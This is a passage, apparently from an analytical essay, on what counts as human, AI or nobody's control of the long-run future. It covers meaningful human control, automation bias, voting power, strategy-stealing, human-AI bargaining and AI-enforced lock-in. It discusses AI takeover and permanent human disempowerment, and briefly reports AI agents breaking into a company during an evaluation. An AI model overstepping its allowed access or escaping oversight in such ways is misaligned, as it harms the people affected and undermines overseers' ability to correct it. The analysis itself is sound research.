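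A system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Suppose an armed drone reliably holds its fire when civilians are near, as its commander would want, in every place where the army uses it. Its programmers know where it would fail, but they think its use is entirely the army's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had little training and believes the drone would work anywhere. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the drone's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between understanding and responsibility, and conclude that a weapon can be outside meaningful human control even though its makers know its limits and nobody means to misuse it.

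Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. Suppose a ranger connects the wolf program to a gun because she wants to protect sheep without harming dogs. She knows the program looks for snow, and she accepts that people will blame her if it kills a dog. Wolves are killing many sheep, so she switches it on in January anyway, and it shoots a husky. She understood the system and accepted responsibility for it, but her wish to spare dogs made no difference to what the gun did.

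Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, because an unlawful attack suits her plan. They count both conditions as satisfied because the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what it will do, so the attack is under human control even though it is a crime.

The conditions also don't require someone to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide shortly before every attack. Others think it could be enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that today's commanders could understand such weapons well enough merely because a procedure requires them to.

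The figurehead case is the reverse, since humans approve everything but can't judge what they approve. Tracking might still hold if the AI systems' drafts would change whenever people's reasons did. Tracing fails unless someone else, perhaps a designer, understands what the systems may do and accepts responsibility for it.

### From philosophy to design and law

Engineers need something more specific than these two conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have. One of its examples is an AI system that scores job applicants' video interviews on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

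- *An explicit moral domain.* Designers must state where the system ought to operate as well as where it can, and must keep it within those limits. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. For the hiring system, designers would have to consider both the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves.
- *Compatible representations.* The people and the AI need pictures of the task, and of each other's limits, that fit together. If "teamwork" means one thing to the employer and another to the program, the scores won't reflect what the employer wants. In a self-driving car, the result could be fatal if the driver believed that the car was in charge and the car's software assigned control to the driver.
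- *Ability and authority.* People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A manager who merely signs off on the hiring system's recommendations has the authority to reject them, but without engaging in the assessment she may lack the ability to use it well.
- *Links between human decisions and the system's actions.* Whoever makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. When something goes wrong, investigators should be able to find the human decisions that led to it, which usually requires good records.

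Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control. A system could have all four and still not be under such control, and they give no general rule for how much of each is enough.

European law overlaps most with the requirement of ability and authority. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts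 on it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Giving people the means to overrule a machine doesn't ensure that they notice when they should. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system and that they were free to ignore. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

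Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together tended to do better than people alone. When the AI was better, they tended to do worse than the AI alone.

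Both works predate today's strongest AI systems, and their results might not apply to well-trained overseers with better tools. But if they do apply, human checking would be least useful where the machines are most capable, as in the figurehead case. The officials might even make the average law worse by intervening. They could still have good reason to keep checking if they caught an occasional disaster, since an average can hide rare but very harmful mistakes. They would also have a harder job than the radiologists, because a law's effects may take decades to appear.

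### Applying the test to a civilisation

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but deliberately leave open whose. The reasons could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic rules set by a public authority, and perhaps not a driver's unusual reading of them. This works because the authority can settle what the rules are when drivers disagree.

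No authority can do this for a whole civilisation. Suppose 60 per cent of people want to settle other planets quickly and 40 per cent want to do it slowly. AI systems can't satisfy both groups. They could follow the majority or look for a compromise, but either way someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant before we can say whether tracking holds. (Whether humanity as a whole can have reasons at all is a separate question.) In the loyal-agents case, tracking holds perfectly if only the ruler's reasons count.

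Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that a system can be under meaningful human control with respect to some people while producing results that society at large finds morally unacceptable. That would be a serious weakness in a test of whether a world is well governed, but it matters less for sorting futures, because the human branch includes worlds where only one human is in control.

A bigger difficulty is that every component of a civilisation could pass the test while the whole fails. Imagine a thousand towns along a river, each with an AI system that manages its water. Every mayor understands the local system and accepts responsibility for it, and every system does what its town's residents have most reason to want. Each town takes 2 million litres a day, or 2 billion in total, but the river can supply only 1.5 billion. If one town took nothing, the others would still take 1.998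 billion and the river would run dry, so restraint by any one town may achieve nothing. All the residents want to keep the river, but this shared reason has no effect on what happens to it. The organisations in the race case may be in a similar position.

Tracing can also fail for a system as a whole. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is unclear who is responsible, and the "problem of many things", in which many technologies also affect one another. Each mayor understands one water system, but perhaps nobody understands what a thousand of these systems do together. One remedy would be to treat the river as a single system, overseen by someone who understands it and can limit every town's share. It is much less clear who could do this for a civilisation.

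The test was also made for a different purpose. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) explains that the phrase is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. But someone can be responsible for a future that nobody can now change. In the founders' charter case, the enforcing systems do what the founders had reason to want, and the founders may have understood the systems and accepted responsibility for them. If the founders' reasons are the relevant ones, both conditions hold a thousand years later, when no living person has any control over the rules.

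The steward could pass too, because it responds to what people want, and its makers may have understood it and accepted responsibility for building it. Tracking requires the steward's behaviour to change when people's reasons do, but it doesn't require that people be able to make the steward responsive again if it stopped. The requirement of ability and authority does, and the steward fails it because people in this world can't overrule the steward.

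The two conditions can also be too strict. The ruler in the loyal-agents case can still control the price of electricity after she stops understanding how her systems supply it. But if nobody else understands the systems either, they fail the tracing condition and so are not under meaningful human control.

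## Partial, nested and shared control

Most control is limited. A ruler who can set the price of electricity but can't judge the next generation of AI systems controls only the first of these questions. A city council decides where people may park but has no say in national defence. The council may also set a school's budget and leave the lessons to the teachers, so each has control at a different level. If it wants a bridge to the town across the river, it needs that town's consent, so the two councils can control the bridge only together.

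Chin and colleagues point out that an agent can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A town council can close a school even if the teachers ignore its advice on homework. But it can't build a bridge to the town across the river if that town refuses. A prediction that humans will keep "some control" over the future could therefore describe several very different worlds.

### Shares of votes and shares of power

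When several parties share control, each one's power can differ from its share of the resources, as voting shows. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses the well-known example of three members who have 50, 49 and 1 votes, where a motion needs 51 to pass. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote have equal power, because either can pass a motion with the 50-vote member and they can't pass one without that member.

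The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the winning groups that would lose without a given member. Call the members A, B and C. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so every winning group includes A.

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, B once and C once. Dividing each count by the total of five gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

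The other standard measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, is based on the orders in which members could join a group one at a time. In each order, the pivot is the member whose votes first bring the total to 51 or more. A member's index is the share of orders in which that member is the pivot. Three members can join in six orders. If A joins first, the total is 50, so whoever joins next is the pivot, which is B in one order and C in the other. A is the pivot in the remaining four orders, so the index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

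By both measures, C has as much power as B, with one forty-ninth as many votes. HKUST's lecture notes *Mathematics and Social Choice Theory* describe a similar case in a Canadian parliament with 109 Liberals, 107 Tories, 31 New Democrats and 17 others. Any two of the three main parties had a majority, so the New Democrats had as much voting power as the Liberals, and the 17 others had none.

The two indices differ because they weight groups differently. In the Shapley-Shubik index, a member i scores:

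$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}$$

Here n is the number of members, and the sum covers every losing group S, of size t, that would win if i joined it. A can join B alone (weight 1/6), C alone (1/6), or B and C together (2/6). The Banzhaf index weights all three equally.

Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, explains that the Shapley-Shubik index comes from a model in which the winners divide a prize, while the Banzhaf index concerns influence over what an organisation does. He compared both with evidence on who really controls British companies and found that the Banzhaf index fitted much better. The Banzhaf index is probably also the better guide to who controls a single policy for all of civilisation, such as whether to settle other planets, though the Shapley-Shubik index might suit a contest over who gets which planets.

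An agent can score high on either index without having control. A can veto any motion but can't pass one alone. A and B together can pass or block any motion, as can A and C.

A party's control depends as much on how the other parties' resources are divided as on their total. Leech notes that a large minority shareholder can effectively control a company if thousands of small investors own the rest, but may have little power if a few large shareholders do. Suppose one investor has 30 of 100 votes and 70 others have one each. If the small investors voted by tossing coins, the large investor would decide the result more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the other 70 votes were instead split equally between two investors who also tossed coins, the investor with 30 votes would decide the result only half the time.

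AI systems that acted as one could similarly dominate billions of scattered people while holding well under half of the world's resources. But people don't vote at random. If the 70 small investors agreed, they would outvote the large investor 70 to 30, so the large investor has control only if something prevents them from organising.

### Ownership pyramids and broad limits

Control can also extend a long way down a hierarchy with very little ownership behind it. Suppose an investor owns 51 per cent of a firm called Top, which owns 51 per cent of Middle, which owns 51 per cent of Bottom. She chooses Top's directors. They use Top's shares to choose Middle's directors, who in turn choose Bottom's. Her share of Bottom's equity is only:

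$$0.51 \times 0.51 \times 0.51 \approx 0.13$$

If Bottom paid out $100 million and each firm passed on its share, she would receive about $13 million. Investors with the other 87 per cent of the equity couldn't overrule her, because they hold only 49 per cent of the votes at each level. With ten firms in the chain, she would control the last one with about 0.12 per cent of its equity.

Every extra firm is also another place where her orders could fail. If each board had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing as its owner wished, an order would reach Bottom intact about 73 per cent of the time, and the last of ten firms only about 35 per cent of the time. Her de facto control would therefore be weaker in the longer chain, even though her legal control would be the same.

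Humans might govern AI systems in a similar way, by setting broad limits and leaving every decision within them to the systems. Making few of the decisions doesn't rule out control. Chin and colleagues note that the Apollo programme had up to 400,000 workers at its height. Those workers must have made nearly all of the programme's decisions, but the United States government chose the goal of putting a man on the moon.

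However, setting limits gives less control than owning a pyramid, because the investor can order Bottom to build ships, while a limit only rules things out. If civilisation has 1,024 possible futures and humans exclude half of them, they have in effect answered one yes-or-no question and left the other nine to the AI systems. If the humans' question was whether people survive, it may matter more than all the rest. But the AI systems would still choose among 512 futures in which people survive, some of them miserable.

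The humans would have much more control if they could add a limit whenever they cared about one of the other nine questions. Their ability to do so may depend on what the AI systems had already done within the old limits. Suppose the only rule was that the systems could use no more than a tenth of the world's land. They could obey it and still come to run all food production, decide what people learned about the results, and leave nobody with the training to check. Tightening the limit might then be legal but too dangerous to try. Losing control at a lower level can therefore mean losing it at a higher one, though it doesn't have to.

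### Could humans keep their share?

So far humans have had a fixed position, either at the top of a hierarchy or with a certain number of votes. In a world with many powerful actors, they might have to compete to keep it.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers whether humans could keep their share by copying their rivals. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it.

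Suppose humans start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has 1 per cent. We can divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, and do it equally well, no group should end up with less influence than the AI. Humans should therefore keep about 99 per cent of the influence, even if they can't stop the AI or give it orders.

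Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in arguments, and he discusses several ways it could fail. Humans need AI systems that serve them as competently as the unaligned AI serves itself, so the assumption fails if alignment is too difficult or too costly, or if people have aligned systems but don't use them. Christiano also worries that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would be worse than dropping out of the competition, since it would add to the AI's share.

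People may also care less than the AI about the distant future. Christiano thinks this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. If humans set aside 40 per cent of their resources for long-term aims and spent the rest, they would have 39.6 units to the AI's 1, or about 97.5 per cent of the resources devoted to shaping the long run.

But the advantage would continue for as long as people kept spending part of what they earned. Suppose the AI reinvests everything and its holdings grow by 3 per cent a year, while humans consume more and theirs grow by 2 per cent. The AI would catch up after about 470 years, and after 1,000 years humans would have about 0.6 per cent of the total. Humans could have started matching the AI's growth at any time, but they would have had to live more frugally for centuries to sustain it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a broader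 worry that, even if people have solved alignment, values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering may be inherently less competitive than values that favour growth and power for their own sake.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes. It would do worse than a rival that plans far ahead for its own ends, and people might not understand the strategies they were supposed to copy. Christiano replied that a user's wish can be as broad as having the AI acquire flexible influence for them, and they need not know how it does so. This may answer the objection about competitiveness, but it makes humans depend on their AI systems to keep handing over the influence those systems gain, as the ruler does in the loyal-agents case.

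*The polarity problem* suggests that if there were many superintelligent AI systems, most of them unaligned, humanity might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Humans would then be in C's position, with a small share of control but a vote that a larger member needs. They would lose that influence if the AI systems could form a winning coalition without them.

### Vetoes, treaties and borders

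Keeping 99 per cent of the influence wouldn't put humans collectively in control if it were divided among 99 groups that wanted different things. Parties that can't overrule one another might block one another, reach an agreement, or divide what they are arguing about.

If each of the two councils on the river has a veto, either can stop the bridge, and things stay as they are unless they agree. If they sign a treaty to build it and share the cost, they have joint control over the bridge for as long as both can be relied on to keep their word. They could also give up on the bridge and each build a ferry landing on its own bank. That would divide one shared decision into two separate ones, and neither council would need the other's consent.

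A treaty may produce a future that no party would have picked. Assadi distinguishes such compromises from the unchosen futures that competition brings about. He counts a future as chosen if it falls within the "bargaining range" of the actors who were dominant beforehand, even if nobody is completely satisfied. That range consists of the deals that every party prefers to no deal.

Suppose humans and AI systems dispute 100 solar systems, and both sides agree that the AI systems would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for all of them. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 solar systems by fighting. On average, a war would leave the AI systems with the equivalent of 60 − 10 = 50 solar systems and humans with 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the AI systems between 50 and 70 solar systems is at least as good for both sides as fighting, so by Assadi's rule every such division would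 be a chosen future.

But a party can have very little say in a future that counts as chosen. If the AI systems had a 95 per cent chance of winning, humans could expect 5 − 10 = −5 from a war. They would do better to surrender all 100 solar systems without a fight, and that outcome would also be within the bargaining range. Assadi's rule helps separate bargains from the results of unchecked competition, but it doesn't show that every party to a bargain had control. When both sides have real bargaining power, humans and AI systems choose the future together, and that future doesn't fit neatly into any of the three branches.

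Parties may also fail to reach a deal that would suit them both. Assadi describes two countries that agree one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If the stronger country receives 60 per cent of the disputed resources, it becomes stronger and may demand more later. The weaker country, expecting this, might prefer to fight now.

Assadi considers several remedies. Each country could place a large sum in escrow and lose it by breaking the treaty. More speculatively, rivals might jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. Each side would have to trust that the other had not secretly tampered with the design. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code that could cheat at nuclear disarmament inspections while looking harmless to expert judges. The winning program would let a country pass off objects with very little nuclear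 material as warheads, so it could take credit for destroying them and keep its real ones.

### Earth for humans, the rest for AI

The divided-holdings case requires more than a division of territory, because the AI systems' side includes the space between Earth and the Sun. If they built enough solar collectors there, Earth would freeze. Since neither side can dislodge the other, something must prevent this, such as a treaty that both sides reliably keep or a threat that humans could carry out.

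A much weaker party can sometimes make such a threat. Assadi observes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but that its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. Distance can also protect a weaker party. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands kept their way of life for a long time because farming peoples couldn't reach them. Some futurists think the physics of space may also favour defence. Earth's defenders wouldn't need to be able to win a war if they could make attackers lose more than Earth is worth to them.

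If Earth had no such protection and the AI systems left it alone only by choice, this would be nested control. Humans would govern Earth the way a city council governs parking, under a higher authority that could overrule them. The case would be close to the steward case and would belong in the AI branch.

As described, though, the humans' position is secure, so they control their own territory, and the AI systems control theirs if they can act together. The two sides can settle some questions only jointly, including whether they stay at peace. To combine these into one share of control, we would have to weight each question. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the galaxy, so the case falls firmly in the AI branch if we count resources, but in the human branch if we ask how people live. Even with a numerical threshold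 for control, we would still have to choose a question.

Humans might not mind having so little. Assadi notes that extra wealth generally seems to add less and less to people's satisfaction. Suppose someone gains one point of satisfaction from every tenfold increase in resources, starting from zero with one star. A billion stars would be worth 9 points to them, and the whole galaxy of 100 billion would be worth 11. They would much rather have a billion stars for certain than a coin toss between the whole galaxy and a single star, which is worth only 5.5 points on average. People like this would have little reason to risk Earth for the stars, which makes a lasting division easier to agree on. Assadi cautions that this pattern describes modern human psychology and could change.

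Control over Earth also doesn't cover everything people want. Earth could provide food, safety, friendship and art for everyone living on it. But someone who wanted as many people as possible to have good lives would value the second billion stars as much as the first, and would think the humans in this case had lost almost everything. Others might want no cruelty anywhere, which control over Earth alone couldn't achieve. They would need a treaty in which the AI systems agreed to avoid cruelty elsewhere. The systems might accept if they gave up little by doing so and humans had something to offer in return, but humans on Earth would struggle to check whether the systems kept their promise in another galaxy.

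## Lasting control: persistence and reversibility

A treaty that protects Earth for fifty years does little to determine what happens over the next ten thousand. To control the long-run future, an agent must either keep the ability to steer it or set its course so firmly that nothing changes it later. In both cases, a tiny yearly risk of failure can make failure very likely over thousands of years.

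### Small risks over long periods

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of losing control for good each year. The chance that it still has control after T years is:

$$(1-p)^T$$

| Yearly chance of losing control | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.004% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
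| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

A ruler with a 0.1 per cent risk of losing power each year has an even chance of lasting almost 700 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. For a reasonable chance of lasting a million years, she needs a yearly risk of about one in a million.

We would rarely know the annual risk p. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or one in a million. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility of the lower risk. If we averaged the two risks first, we would get about 0.05 per cent a year and wrongly conclude that lasting that long was almost impossible. Whether anyone could control the very distant future therefore depends mostly on whether extremely stable arrangements are possible.

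There is no natural answer to how long control must last. If we require a 90 per cent chance that it lasts 10,000 years, the yearly risk of losing it can't be much above one in 100,000. If we required a million years, we would have to count many worlds with powerful rulers as worlds that nobody controls.

A branch can also outlast every agent in it. For example, human governments might replace one another every fifty years while AI systems never gain power. But if each government undid its predecessor's work, none would control what the world looked like in a thousand years.

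### Lock-in

A feature of civilisation is locked in when it will persist for a very long time and is very hard to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines the moment of lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. Before that moment, the observer would be notably uncertain about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards they would give real probability to far fewer outcomes. *What is lock-in?* includes a looser definition, which requires only that a feature will very probably last for a very long time. This definition also covers features that were never in doubt, such as the daily sunrise.

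The philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in by whether key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying who has which options, which is difficult if, for example, someone has created beings that dislike certain changes. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers might be able to change their society but never do so, and he considers such cases central to lock-in.

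Lock-in doesn't require anyone to be in control. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in event. Another would occur if many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and could never coordinate again.

### Could AI make institutions last for millions of years?

Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century relied partly on the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called this idea a weak point and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported his discussion of it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made the case in much more detail. It argues from four premises that institutions run by AGI could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim is about what would be feasible, not what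 people are likely to do.

**Digital storage can preserve an institution's goals without corruption.** The people who wrote the Bible didn't record enough of their thinking for us to know what they would say about a new technology. A stored digital mind could answer such questions. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing copies and keeping the majority version. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

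**AI systems can serve those goals**, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that they do. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that already dominated the world would find this easier, because it could use AI systems no more capable than humans, study them for as long as it liked, and ban faster but less trustworthy alternatives. However, unaligned AI might take over before any institution reached that position.

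**The systems will stay loyal.** An AI system has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals, as it often does in people. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them vote.

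A vote among the copies would remove random errors but not an error that every copy made. The original system would also have to learn about the present before judging it, and its judgment might depend on the order in which it learned the facts. If the copies kept disagreeing, the institution could choose a safe option and ban the question. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. That might make it very stable, but its values would survive only because nobody could examine them. If careful moral thinking always leads to similar conclusions, institutions that allowed it couldn't preserve very different values.

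**Nothing will overthrow the institution.** Invasions, succession crises, new technologies and rebellions have ended many regimes. A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and AI systems needn't age. A dominant institution would also have the resources to assign an AI system to watch every person.

Removing one of these dangers may not help much. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, which on its own would leave only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation could do better, since it could survive for years without sunlight, but it would still be vulnerable to a more powerful alien civilisation.

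Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals and defending the institution than about building loyal AI systems and keeping them loyal. They are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating.

They also suggest that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. But small risks add up here too. If each year brings a 0.1 per cent chance that some group builds one, the chance of it happening within 1,000 years is about 63 per cent.

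### From ten years to a million

MacAskill argues that today's choices could have lasting effects because several causes of change might end together. Leaders could live indefinitely, people could choose the values of the next generation, and a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology. This is his stronger reply to the common objection that the effects of today's choices will disappear, as the effects of most past choices seem to have done. He also compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still settles in one slot. That comparison shows only that a long period of change can end.

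MacAskill also argues that rulers needn't secure their power forever at the start. They might make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

This would invalidate the assumption of a constant yearly risk. If the rulers had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every decade, they would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. If the risk was instead 10 per cent in each period, and each period was twice as long as the last, starting with a decade, they would have a 17 per cent chance of still being in power after 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, their chance of never losing power would be about 81 per cent, and most of the danger would come in the early decades.

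Effects can last without lock-in this strong. MacAskill uses the broader term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but it could still matter which country had won.

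He even thinks America's founders could turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the founders' liberal values into institutions that AI enforces. That would be enormous influence but not control, because the founders had no reliable way to bring it about.

### Losing control for a while and losing it for good

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control over AI systems by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a loss of control affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. Interrupting that process does not include undoing the harm already done.

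- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI moved to contain them, so this was a limited loss of control, far from the strict kind.

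To place examples on the scale, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a case that is mild but permanent. They also leave human disempowerment out of scope. A peaceful and prosperous world in which people could never again decide anything important would be very hard to place on this scale, although it is one of the main cases the AI branch has to cover.

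Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI systems isn't enough, and neither is a temporary loss of influence.

| | People could restore their influence | People could never restore it |
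| --- | --- | --- |
| People have meaningful influence | Ordinary delegation | A last chance to keep it |
| People have lost meaningful influence | Temporary disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment |

The top right cell describes people who still have a say but would never recover it if they lost it. They are in a much more dangerous position than people who delegate just as much but could regain their say.

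It may be very hard to tell whether a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Suppose people have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of regaining their influence. They would have about a 61 per cent chance of still being without it after 500 years, even though they could recover at any time. To show that a loss is permanent, we need to explain what blocks every realistic way back. For instance, loyal machines might guard every power station and replace any machine that people disabled.

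This definition concerns what people have lost, so we can't use it to tell whether AI systems have gained control, but it does help with timing. If AI systems ruled for 300 years and people then recovered the ability to choose civilisation's course, that world needn't belong in the AI branch. It might still belong there if the systems had used those years to settle something nobody could undo, such as who owned the other stars.

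### Setting a course and steering

A space probe has only enough fuel for one burn, so its engineers choose its destination at launch, and after that nobody can turn it. A probe with plenty of fuel and a working radio could reach the same place, but its engineers could change its destination on the way. Both groups of engineers can control where their probe goes, but the first group's control ends with the burn, while the second group's lasts for the whole flight.

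One-time control requires great foresight, because whoever sets the course has to know what each choice will lead to and correctly predict what they will want later. Continuing control lets mistakes be corrected, but someone has to remain able to correct them, and each year there is some risk that no one will be.

People could lock in a procedure for making decisions and still control what they decide. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes. AI systems could then protect the voting procedure for a million years while each generation chose its own laws.

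America's founders disagreed about how long their work should last. Assadi quotes John Adams's 1787 prediction that the country's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Thomas Jefferson thought that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson wrote that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

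Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) draws on Jefferson to recommend that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. It cites Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network, as an example of temporary agreements working. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. A renewal date would preserve control only if people could bear the consequences of letting the arrangement lapse. If AI systems supplied all the food and would stop when their charter expired, people would renew the charter regardless of its terms.

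### The founders' charter

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might set up something like the founders' charter. The power would train an AI system to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, and would give the system authority over the police and the army. It would also store copies of the system in several places and reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

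Assadi thinks humanity would have chosen its future in a world like this, as long as some humans once decided which goals the AI systems would pursue. There is a good case for this view, since civilisation would have followed whatever rules the founders wrote. The systems that enforce the charter cannot change its aims, so they resemble a thermostat that someone else has set. It would also be odd if the founders lost credit for the result because their plan worked too well. A loophole that let later generations undo everything would have reduced the founders' effect on the future.

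An agent can decide on a goal without controlling what follows from it. Suppose the founders told their systems to maximise industrial output, and the systems covered the continents with factories. The founders would have chosen the goal but not that world. Assadi accepts that choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and leaves open whether anyone could have enough. To have one-time control, the founders must understand roughly what their charter will do, and the charter must reliably do it.

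Chin and colleagues' requirement that an agent be able to reset its goals leads to a different verdict. If one of the charter's rules turns out to be cruel a thousand years later, everyone might want to repeal it and have no way to do so. To say that humans control this world would be misleading to the people who live in it. The enforcing systems can't repeal the rule either, so control has lapsed and the world belongs in the nobody branch. (If the charter contained vague commands such as "promote justice", the systems would have to decide what these meant. They might then control a good deal, and the world would move towards the AI branch.)

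If control requires the power to reset goals, then, awkwardly, an immortal ruler could lose control by making one of her own preferences permanent. MacAskill expects that people may one day be able to make their own beliefs or preferences unshakeable. Suppose an immortal ruler did this to her wish that everyone follow her religion. Her machines would still obey any order, but she could never want to give a different one. By the strict definition, she would lose control over the world's religion on the day she fixed her preference, even though her subjects might notice no change.

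The strict definition also groups together worlds that most people would distinguish. Suppose humans write a charter that nobody can amend in one world, and misaligned AI systems write one in another. A thousand years later, nobody is in control of either world, so both belong in the nobody branch. A forecaster worried about AI takeover would probably rather sort them by who made the original choice, which puts one in the human branch and the other in the AI branch. Someone deciding whether to sign such a charter has more reason to ask who could change it afterwards.

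## Outcomes that nobody controls

Nobody controls a world under an unamendable charter, because the only people who could have chosen other rules are long gone. A world full of capable people and machines, all making decisions, can also be out of anyone's control.

A world belongs in the nobody branch on a given question if no organised agent can reliably settle that question as it chooses. An organised agent can be a person, an AI system, or a group that has a working way to adopt a shared goal and act on it.

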